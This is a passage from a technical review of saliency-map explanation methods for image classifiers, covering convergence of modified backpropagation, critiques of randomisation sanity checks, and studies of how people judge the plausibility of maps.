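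Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. The conditions on the columns matter because the identity matrix [1 0; 0 1], for example, has perpendicular columns and passes each unit's relevance down without mixing it, so multiplying by it never brings the product's columns closer to parallel.

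Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation using non-negative random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the product converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every filter as one pixel wide. Larger filters in a real network mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, which slows convergence across the whole image.

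### Measuring the loss

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with random numbers and ran the rest of the backward pass as usual. They repeated this with different random numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the two signals at each lower layer. If the similarity rises to 1, the lower layers produce the same map from any signal. They called the measure cosine similarity convergence and applied it to 200 photographs, with five random vectors for each.

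The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for LRP with the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999, so convergence does not require a very deep network.

| Method | Does it converge? | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the z⁺ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Yes | They multiply non-negative matrices |
| LRP with positive contributions weighted 2 and negative ones 1 | Yes | Measured; the theorem does not cover it |
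| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Yes | Measured, with partial theoretical support |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Yes | Measured; they discard negative or small gradients |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions affect each other |
| Gradient map, gradient times input | No | They use the signed weights |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | No | They average true gradients |
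| Grad-CAM | No | It stops at the last convolutional layer |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use estimates of the input pattern that each unit detects. Guided backpropagation and its relatives apply a ReLU or a threshold to the backpropagated signal, so their backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices and the rank-one theorem does not apply to them. One relative, RectGrad, keeps only the largest 2 per cent of the signals in the version Sixt and colleagues tested. They regarded the failure of guided backpropagation and its relatives as a different kind and referred to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for the explanation.

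DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that negative contributions prevent convergence. It compares each unit's activity on the photograph with its activity on a reference picture, and it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

The same methods failed when the researchers changed the class or the weights. They used the similarity index SSIM to compare each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. Converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomising VGG-16's weights from the top layer down separated the methods into the same two groups. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) found that RectGrad and one variant of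 LRP were as insensitive to random weights as guided backpropagation.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The bug accounts for at least part of the overstated result that Adebayo and colleagues corrected.

Several researchers had noticed that the LRP family is only weakly sensitive to the class and tried to fix this. One approach uses signed contributions in the dense layers and mostly positive ones in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps respond to the class. But Sixt and colleagues found that the dense layers changed only the brightness of whole regions, while the fine structure within each region stayed the same. Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation.

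The fine lines in such maps may also direct attention to the wrong features. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape, and classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". Methods that favour contours would draw a viewer's eye to the shape of the cat.

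## Disputes over the randomisation tests, 2021–2025

The randomisation tests of 2018 replaced visual impressions with a comparison between networks. This comparison can also mislead, because a map may stay the same even if the method is not at fault, or change for reasons that are not evidence in the method's favour. From 2021, several groups of researchers argued that both happen, although most accepted that an explanation should depend on the network it explains.

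### Photographs with one object

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the outcome of the weight randomisation test depends on the images used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an accurate map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also preserves the digit's shape, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps are then similar even if both are accurate. They suspected that ImageNet has the same problem, since its photographs tend to show one centred object.

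They expressed this in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the network learns and also which pictures researchers use to test its maps. To isolate the effect of the weights, one has to compare the trained and random networks separately for each task. For a picture x, the effect is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x),

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the picture. The 2018 experiments covered only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore invented tasks in which the correct map is known and does not cover the whole picture.

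In the first experiment, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete ones. Even on a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. In the second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the gradient map both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

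The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy. When an espresso appeared beside a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso. Before fine-tuning, or with random weights, they highlighted both photographs.

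These results show that training can remove an entire object from a guided backpropagation map. The "dead zones" that Nie and colleagues described are a likely explanation. If a network's task never requires it to identify baboons, its convolutional layers can learn not to respond to them.

This does not justify using guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has logits for both espresso and baboon, so its convolutional layers have to respond to both, and the user chooses which class to explain. Earlier studies, unlike Yona and Greenfeld, compared one network's maps for two classes in the same picture, and found that the guided maps were nearly identical. Confounding by the task cannot explain that finding, because the network and the photograph stayed the same.

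Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested ordinary pretrained networks on two-by-two grids of photographs, each of a different class. They measured what share of each map's positive score fell on the photograph of the chosen class. A map that spread its scores evenly would put a quarter there. When maps were computed at the pixels of VGG-19 and ResNet-152, guided backpropagation, the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients all did poorly, with positive scores nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it.

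Some of those outside scores may be correct, since two breeds of dog share features and the whole grid can influence a logit. Rao and colleagues therefore also cut the connections between each logit and the other three photographs. All these methods then placed their scores almost perfectly, because no gradient could reach the disconnected photographs. Guided backpropagation evidently omits parts of a picture that a network cannot use, but that is much easier than separating the evidence for two classes the network can recognise.

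Yona and Greenfeld concluded that if guided backpropagation and the gradient map both pass a carefully designed test, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them. They did not claim that guided backpropagation is better than the gradient map.

### Why static gets the best score

One reply to Yona and Greenfeld is that the choice of photographs cannot fully explain the results, because Adebayo and colleagues used the same photographs for every method, and the gradient map changed while the guided map barely did. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned such comparisons because a map can change a great deal simply by being noisy.

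They started from a conflict between two tests, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In an occlusion test, it did substantially better than all three. The occlusion test took the 30 patches that a map scored highest, replaced them with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Several versions of LRP also did well on occlusion and badly on randomisation.

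Part of the explanation lies in the similarity index SSIM. For a small window in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

Here μ is a map's average score in the window, σ² is its variance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. A method does well in the randomisation test if its SSIM is low. As long as the covariance is not negative, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero, as it is on average for two independent pictures of static.

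Suppose the two averages are equal, both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If a method's maps still have a covariance of 0.5 after randomisation, their SSIM is 1.01/2.01, or about 0.50. A program that generates new random noise for every network has an expected covariance of 0, which gives an SSIM of 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. This counts as a far better result because the test treats lower similarity as better. Binder and colleagues proved that rank correlation has the same weakness.

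They also tried a measure based on squared differences. They scaled each map so that its average squared score was 1, which makes the average squared difference between two maps equal to

1 + 1 − 2E[AB] = 2 − 2E[AB].

For two unrelated maps whose scores average zero, E[AB] is zero and the result is 2. The gradient map and integrated gradients scored close to 2, as random noise would. But an accurate method could also score 2 if the random network's derivatives were unrelated to the trained network's. The measure therefore cannot distinguish the effect of the new weights from the effect of noise.

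In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to random weights. They suggested that randomising the weights may itself make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

The scores in a noisy map can still contain information about the network that the noise hides. When Rao and colleagues heavily blurred the integrated gradients maps of VGG-19, the maps located the correct photograph in the grid better than Grad-CAM did.

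### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argued that even an accurate map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. The network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output of g, whatever the weights of g, so a faithful map scores it zero both before and after randomisation. In an experiment with VGG-16, the LRP maps showed the outline of a fish and left a lake and some grass dark in both cases.

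Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to remain important. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives some large activities and some small ones, and every large activity is at least K times every small one. The unit's weights are Gaussian with a mean of zero. If the large activities together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones together exceed it is at most

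½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of small activities / number of large ones).

If small and large activities are equally common and K is 10, this is about 3 per cent. If small activities are nine times as common as large ones, it rises to about 9 per cent. A bird that strongly activates the trained layers will therefore probably still influence the output after the layers above are randomised, and a faithful map may still show it. The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues relied on experiments to extend it to whole networks.

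This is a good defence of methods that keep the signs of their scores, but a weaker one of guided backpropagation. The theorem concerns the size of a contribution, and the random weights are as likely to make the bird lower the logit for "junco" as raise it. A faithful map should show whether the bird raised or lowered the logit, and Binder and colleagues recommend comparing signed scores. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU, so its map shows this difference poorly. The argument also relies on trained lower layers, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided map still looked like the photograph when every layer was random.

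Randomisation tests have a separate problem in networks with skip connections. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. The network had changed little, so a faithful map should also have changed little. This objection applies to tests that randomise a single layer of a network with skip connections, but not to the main 2018 experiment, which used Inception v3, a network without them.

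The occlusion result that prompted these arguments is also open to doubt. Blurring changes a patch only if the patch contains detail, so a map that marks edges will select patches that blurring changes a lot, even if the map contains no information about the network. An edge detector might therefore have done well too, but the comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect criterion and that other ways of altering the image would give different measurements. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one.

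### Rejecting a method and ranking methods

Researchers can use the randomisation test to reject a method or to rank several. To reject a method, they need to assume only that a map that does not depend on the weights cannot explain what the weights do. Ranking requires them to assume that a map is better the more it changes, which the example of static shows is false. Binder and colleagues accepted the first assumption and wrote that the similarity score should serve only as a "binary test" of whether randomisation affects the explanation.

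The objection about noise therefore does not weaken the case against guided backpropagation, because noise can help a bad method pass but cannot explain why a map stays the same. The objections about single objects and surviving activity are more relevant because they describe how a good method could fail. To rule them out, a researcher has to check that randomisation changed the network's behaviour and that the correct map should have changed too. For guided backpropagation, the comparisons between classes and the mathematical analysis by Nie and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on a similarity score.

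A yes-or-no test still needs a rule for what counts as a change, and the 2018 paper set none. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the 2018 paper's measures distinguished maps that looked very similar.

Researchers still rank methods by this test, or read too much into a pass:

- *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity after randomisation and took it to suggest that its maps show what the model sees.
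- *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, states that a strong method should give low similarity in the label randomisation test.
- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the shortcomings of randomising from the top, then describes the setting with the lowest similarity as "best", in quotation marks.
- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores each explanation as one minus the absolute correlation, so static would get nearly full marks.

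The test also remains a routine check. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied it to 200 X-rays, randomising the final classification layer and then the last block of the network.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test with two new versions. The first averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second drops the similarity measure and records how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. They reported that both were more reliable than the original. The second should no longer give static high scores, because static is equally complex before and after the weights are randomised. It could overrate guided backpropagation, though, because Nie and colleagues found that the method produces something like a line drawing from a trained network and a fuller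 picture from a random one. If the fuller picture counts as more complex, guided backpropagation could pass while redrawing the image.

### The object-detector result

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, reported a case in which guided backpropagation appeared to pass a randomisation test. They randomised the weights of three object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and name them, and examined how the maps changed for 15 detections. They scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the map looked like an edge detector's output and whether its texture had changed. The highest possible score was 7. The smoothed versions in the table use SmoothGrad.

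| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Smoothed guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On EfficientDet-D0, the smoothed guided map turned into noise as the weights became random. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the test's outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

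The guided rule changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. As the researchers note, guided backpropagation therefore acts like the plain gradient on this detector. The smoothed version that passed the randomisation test was in effect ordinary SmoothGrad. On SSD, the smoothed guided map behaved like an edge detector, and on Faster R-CNN it showed a checkerboard pattern. The study provides no evidence that the guided rule itself can pass.

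The study also shows how much the verdict depends on what the researcher counts as a pass. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their discussion that every method passed the weight test, because every map changed in some respect. In their conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0's explanations pass both the weight test and the label test.

### The alignment account

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argued that maps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition show the input information that the network uses in its decision, not the importance of each pixel. On this reading, a map's resemblance to the photograph is expected and does not count against it.

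All four methods filter out some of the backward signal, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the filtering makes the signal overlap more with the activity of the layer below. Suppose the lower layer has activities of 2 and 1, and two active units above it have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receive gradients of 1 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes down (1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with (2, 1). Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and passes down (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.89.

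The overlap is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's gradient multiplied by its activity. Those activities are positive, so every negative gradient lowers the sum and removing it raises the sum.

One theorem in the paper shows that with enough random filters, a network with one hidden layer gives a map approximately proportional to the input. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues to the other methods and to non-Gaussian weights, provided their distribution is the same in every direction. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions on the weights, a signal that matches one layer's activity will match the input better than a random signal would. The resemblance can therefore build up from layer to layer.

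Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary backward rule with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top. The map became more similar to the input as more layers used the new rule, and the increase was larger in the random network than in the trained one.

Zheng and colleagues also challenged two rival explanations. The first was the rank-one convergence that Sixt and colleagues had proved for methods using non-negative matrices. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content, so the maps do respond to some changes in those layers. This limits the rank-one explanation but does not refute the theorem, because removing most of a layer's connections can violate the theorem's conditions.

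The second was Binder and colleagues' argument about large activities. Zheng and colleagues made some maps using only the top 10 per cent of a layer's activities, and others using only the bottom 10 per cent of those above zero. The two kinds of map differed when they started from a low layer, but not when they started from a high one. Large activities are evidently not needed to produce the usual picture. This is good evidence about how the maps arise, but it does not show which activities determine the network's answer.

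The claim that the maps show information used in the decision needs separate support. Zheng and colleagues rescaled each guided backpropagation map to the pixel range of the photograph and gave it to the network as a new picture. They then compared the contributions to the class score with those from the original:

S = 1 − ‖c_map − c_photo‖₁ / ‖c_photo‖₁,

where c is the list of contributions from the last layer's features and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A score of 1 means that the contributions are identical. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 that was 92.47 per cent accurate, the scores formed two clusters. The network was more often right about photographs in the higher cluster.

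That correlation may be useful for predicting errors, but the score does not measure how well a map explains a decision. A method that returned the photograph unchanged would always get a perfect score of 1. A high score shows that the map preserves enough of the picture for the network to respond to it much as it does to the original, as one would also expect from input recovery.

The researchers also used networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. They reported that the guided maps correctly highlighted the triggers. For two of the four attacks, BadNet and Dynamic, the map alone was enough to reproduce the network's response. This is some evidence that the maps contain relevant information. A stronger test would compare them with maps of the same pictures from a network without the backdoor, since a method that redraws the input will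 also redraw a visible trigger.

The account explains the insensitivity to random weights well, but that explanation weakens its own interpretation. If a random network's map resembles the photograph more closely than a trained network's, the resemblance cannot show what the network learned to use. At most, the map shows what information reaches the active units. A trained network filters out some of the background, and its map can show that this information has been lost, but the information that remains may not affect the choice of class.

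The account fits less well with the evidence on class sensitivity, which the paper does not test. The information that supports "cat" should differ from that supporting "dog", yet earlier studies found almost the same guided map for both. The first theorem gives the same result for any class, because its approximation to the map contains only x. Under this theorem, the map for a photograph of a cat and a dog would look like a drawing of both animals, whichever one the user asks about.

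## What people reward when they judge a map

Guided backpropagation maps are sharp, resemble the photograph, and usually cover the object the viewer expects the network to use. A viewer's preference for these maps therefore cannot show which of these qualities the viewer preferred.

Other pictures have only some of these qualities. A bright dot on the road beside a car is sharp, but it looks nothing like the photograph and misses the car. An edge detector's drawing of the whole street resembles the photograph but doesn't single out the car. A soft blob over the car covers the expected object but shows none of its lines.

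### Coverage of the expected object

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how people decide whether a map matches an object. They recruited 49 people through the website Prolific and 41 college students, and gave each person 60 trials. In each trial, the person saw an ImageNet photograph with its object outlined, along with nine displays of the same Grad-CAM map, and selected every display that captured the object. The researchers told participants that the highlighted area should mostly cover the object, mostly stay within it and include its most characteristic parts.

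A third of the maps were too large. They covered at least 75 per cent of the object, but at most 25 per cent of their highlighted area lay on it. Another third were too small. They covered at most 25 per cent of the object, and at least 75 per cent of their highlighted area lay on it. The rest partially overlapped the object. Although the instructions warned against both faults, people accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine displays when the map was too large and 2.41 when it was too small.

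These counts reflect how the maps were displayed as well as people's taste. The nine displays used different cut-offs for what to show, and a high cut-off can shrink an oversized highlight until it fits the object. People tended to choose higher cut-offs for the oversized maps.

Even so, the result suggests that people would rate a faithful map poorly if the network relies on a small part of an object, such as a dog's ears. Zhao and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but they made maps for each of the network's five highest-ranked classes. A map could therefore correctly explain the score for "grass" and still be a poor match for the outlined beagle.

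### The same map in different displays

The way a map is displayed can change a viewer's judgment even though the map's faithfulness stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three groups of 30 participants. One group saw masks, which show only the pixels above a cut-off. Another saw contour lines at five levels, and the third saw heatmaps with a continuous range of colours. The contours and heatmaps used the same colour scale, so the experiment tested the effects of the amount of detail and the range of values shown, but not the choice of colours.

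When a map barely overlapped the object, the type of display made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap grew, people accepted contours and heatmaps more readily than masks. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the highlight and the object by the total area the two cover together. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, their statistical model predicts about 0.85 more accepted displays with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks.

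In one example, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps made from a map of a polar bear, while another accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same map. The network and its scores were the same in both cases. The map had two bright areas joined by a narrow, dimmer strip. The heatmap showed the strip faintly and let the viewer discount the dim region around the bear, but the mask could split the bear in two.

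Display settings also matter for older comparisons, such as the one by Smilkov and colleagues, who chose theirs for clarity. A comparison by eye needs the same settings for every method, and preferably several settings, since one range of values may suit one method better than another.

### Sharpness

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also gives some evidence that people prefer simple maps. They measured the entropy of each map, which is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when scores are spread over many values. People accepted high-entropy maps less often, especially when those maps were too large. But these were Grad-CAM maps, which are all coarse, so the result is weak evidence of how people judge the thin lines of guided backpropagation.

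In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared finer maps, made from gradients, for three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added layer that smooths the network's feature maps. In adversarial training, researchers slightly alter each training picture in the way that most increases the network's error, then train the network to classify the altered picture correctly.

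Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 small pictures from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which version of the network had produced each map. They also compared the three maps of each picture side by side and chose the most comprehensible one. They chose the map from the network with adversarial training and smoothing 58 per cent of the time, the map from the network with adversarial training alone 27 per cent of the time, and the ordinary network's map 15 per cent of the time. They often described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy.

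Concentration of the scores does not fully explain the students' choices. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.49 for the ordinary network, 0.68 after adversarial training, and 0.67 after adversarial training with smoothing. Students chose the maps with smoothing twice as often as those from adversarial training alone, though the two were about equally concentrated. They complained that the maps without smoothing missed structure around the object, and praised those with smoothing for matching it better. Both coverage and resemblance to the photograph may have influenced their choice.

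This comparison does not hold faithfulness fixed either. Each map shows the true derivatives of its own network, but derivatives may explain one network better than another. A cleaner test would show people several maps of the same network that are equally accurate but have different amounts of speckle.

### Resemblance to the photograph

None of these experiments tests resemblance to the photograph on its own. Zhao and colleagues used maps too coarse to trace edges, and Bhusal and colleagues changed the network, the speckle and the visible structure together. It is plausible that people reward maps for redrawing the photograph's edges, but the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from researchers' preference for guided backpropagation, whose maps are also sharp and usually cover the object.

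A direct test of whether edges make people trust a map more would need a network whose reliance on each region is known. Researchers could train a classifier on artificial scenes in which only one shape determines the label, then make two maps with matching total scores for each region. One map would spread each region's score evenly, and the other would concentrate it along the edges inside that region. Viewers would say which map they trusted more and name the shape that determined the label. If they trusted the edge-like map more but named the shape no more accurately, the edges would have increased their trust without giving them more information.

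### Confidence and correct answers

People might reasonably trust the maps they like if those maps also helped them understand the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from saliency maps which of two cues a network relied on. The paper is mainly about TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a class score.

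The researchers wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these photographs, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption, and then tested each network on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network had relied on the picture if it still classified these photographs well. By this test, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption when classifying cabs.

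Kim and colleagues then showed maps to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The maps came from two of the networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions, and were made with two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and saliency method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

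Across 120 maps and 300 tasks, the workers identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had understood the network.

In the cab photographs, the workers thought the caption mattered more for the network trained with correct captions, and they saw no clear difference between the two cues for the network trained with random captions. The second judgment is the clearer failure, because random captions contain no information about the class. The right answer is less certain for the network trained with correct captions, because a network that classifies pictures well without captions may still use them when they are present.

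The experiment cannot distinguish bad maps from good maps that workers misread. Viewers may notice small, high-contrast letters even when their scores are low. Integrated gradients can also make letters visible merely because it multiplies gradients by pixel values. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right cue, the other did not, so a person who saw only one method's maps could not know whether to believe them.

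The comparison with TCAV was less direct because Kim and colleagues checked its scores against the networks' accuracy themselves instead of asking workers to interpret them. The result is evidence against trusting a viewer's confidence in a saliency map, but it does not show that people would have understood TCAV better. The experiment also did not include guided backpropagation.

The Grad-CAM studies had already found a similar gap between opinion and understanding. Workers rated networks' reliability from guided backpropagation maps, even though those maps did not help them name the class. Almost a decade later, Bhusal and colleagues asked students how sufficient and trustworthy saliency maps seemed, but did not give them a task that could show whether they understood the networks.

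### The case for plausibility as an aim

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue in *There Is More to Attention* that plausibility measures should take precedence over other criteria. Their main reason is that saliency maps are meant for people, so an evaluation should measure directly whether people can interpret them. They add that plausible maps give some insight into the model's decision, and that an explanation can be useful without being strictly faithful.

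People have some reason to reward plausible maps. Even a perfectly accurate map explains nothing if nobody can read it, and the usual tests of faithfulness also have serious problems. Plausibility can even be the main goal when a map serves a purpose other than explaining the network. For example, maps used to teach people to recognise birds succeed if the students learn to do so. A map can direct students to a useful marking on the wing even if the network relied on the beak.

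Ayyar and colleagues study vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. For each head, the researchers multiply the weights through the layers and keep only the values well above that head's average. They then combine the heads into a map. A second version also uses gradients, so its maps depend on the class being explained.

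The study measured plausibility by comparing the maps with records of where people had looked or pointed, rather than by asking people whether the maps were convincing or clear. One collection contains gaze recordings of people identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs. The other, SALICON, uses mouse movements as a substitute for gaze. These records show what attracted people's attention, which is a rather indirect measure of whether a map helps them understand a network.

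The results on the Mexican buildings show that a map can match human gaze relatively well without explaining why the network chose one class over another. The first version of the method ignores the output layer, so it gives the same map for every class. Its maps had an average correlation of 0.450 with human gaze, compared with 0.417 for AttnLRP and 0.388 for Grad-CAM. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and its maps do depend on the class. A user who wanted to know why the network chose "Colonial" and not "Modern" would get no help from the first version's map, which is identical for both.

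Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) stated the main objection in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. If a model's decision is biased, they wrote, a correct explanation will probably look implausible. A measure that rewards agreement with people will then penalise the correct map in the cases where someone most needs to see it.

They also tested a "centre-biased" map that uses no network and is just a blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every photograph. On 50 SALICON photographs, its average correlation with the record of human attention was 0.35. Guided backpropagation scored 0.24, the gradient map 0.20 and Grad-CAM 0.28. Only two of the seven real methods beat the blob, SmoothGrad with 0.39 and ML-FEM with 0.57.

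Xu-Darme and colleagues also treated each map and each attention record as a distribution and measured how much the two overlapped. The blob scored 0.33 on this measure, below all seven real methods. But a user who relied on correlation alone would have preferred the fixed blob to most of the methods that examine the network.

Among the seven real methods, those whose maps correlated more closely with human attention also tended to score worse for correctness. Xu-Darme and colleagues used six measures of correctness, and plausibility had a negative rank correlation with each of them, averaging −0.48. Seven methods are too few to establish a general conflict, and some of the correctness measures are unreliable. A fake map that marks everything except a corner of the picture got the best score on one of them. Still, the results don't support the idea that a plausible map is likely to be correct.

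Ayyar and colleagues did not have to choose between the two goals for their own method. Its class-specific version matched human attention well and had the best scores in a removal test on both collections with attention records. In that test, they removed patches in order of importance, starting once with the most important and once with the least, and compared the effects on the network's output. On ImageNet, for which they had no attention records, AttnLRP scored 8.69 and their class-specific method 8.33. These results support the method but not the rule of putting plausibility first, because that rule matters only when a more plausible map is less faithful.

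Plausibility is a reasonable basis for choosing between displays of the same scores, or between methods that did equally well on other tests. But choosing a plausible map over a more faithful one defeats the purpose if the user wants to find out what the network relied on.

### When a viewer's expectation is useful

A viewer's expectations can still help find faults in a network. Suppose an engineer examines 100 car classifiers, of which 70 rely on the car and 30 on the road, with a saliency method that marks the region a classifier relies on 80 per cent of the time.

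| | Method marks the car | Method marks the road |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the car (70) | 56 | 14 |
| Network relies on the road (30) | 6 | 24 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 |

When the method marks the road, the chance that the network relies on it rises from 30 per cent to 63 per cent (24 in 38), so the surprising map gives the engineer a good reason to investigate. If a drawing program always traced the car, it would mark it 100 times, and the engineer would learn nothing about any of the classifiers.

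The engineer could instead blame the saliency method whenever it marks the road, but that would be a mistake in 24 of the 38 cases. If the engineer replaced the method with one that always marked the car, every map would look right and the engineer would miss all 30 faulty networks. Expecting a map to mark the car helps the engineer judge the networks, but it is a misleading way to choose the method.

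A viewer's expectation about what a saliency map should highlight is useful once there is independent evidence that the map depends on what the network uses. It is more useful if it comes from knowledge of the subject. A doctor may know which signs indicate a disease, for example, while an ordinary viewer may know only where the largest object is. In either case, a mismatch between the map and the expectation is a reason for a further test, such as covering the surprising region or checking the network's errors.

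Kim and colleagues give a good example from medicine, although it involves TCAV scores rather than a saliency map. To compute a score, the user collects examples of a concept and random examples, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by the activity they produce in one layer of the network. The trained classifier gives a direction in that layer that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures in a class for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. If the step raises the score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.8.

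The researchers applied this to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more advanced stage scored fairly high. Here medical expectation helped to identify a possible fault in the network, and the network's errors supported this, because it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

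Expectations about what a map should show can also lead researchers to remove a warning. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) studies Grad-CAM maps for photographs affected by blur, colour shifts or changes in lighting. The network correctly classified one blurred photograph as "fish", but the map marked the man in the picture instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such maps show what mattered to the network's answer for the altered photograph, but regard them as misleading because they do not match what people expect.

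Their remedy was to train a new network to produce maps like those of an ordinary network on clear photographs. Its training objective was

L = L_class + ω · L_map,

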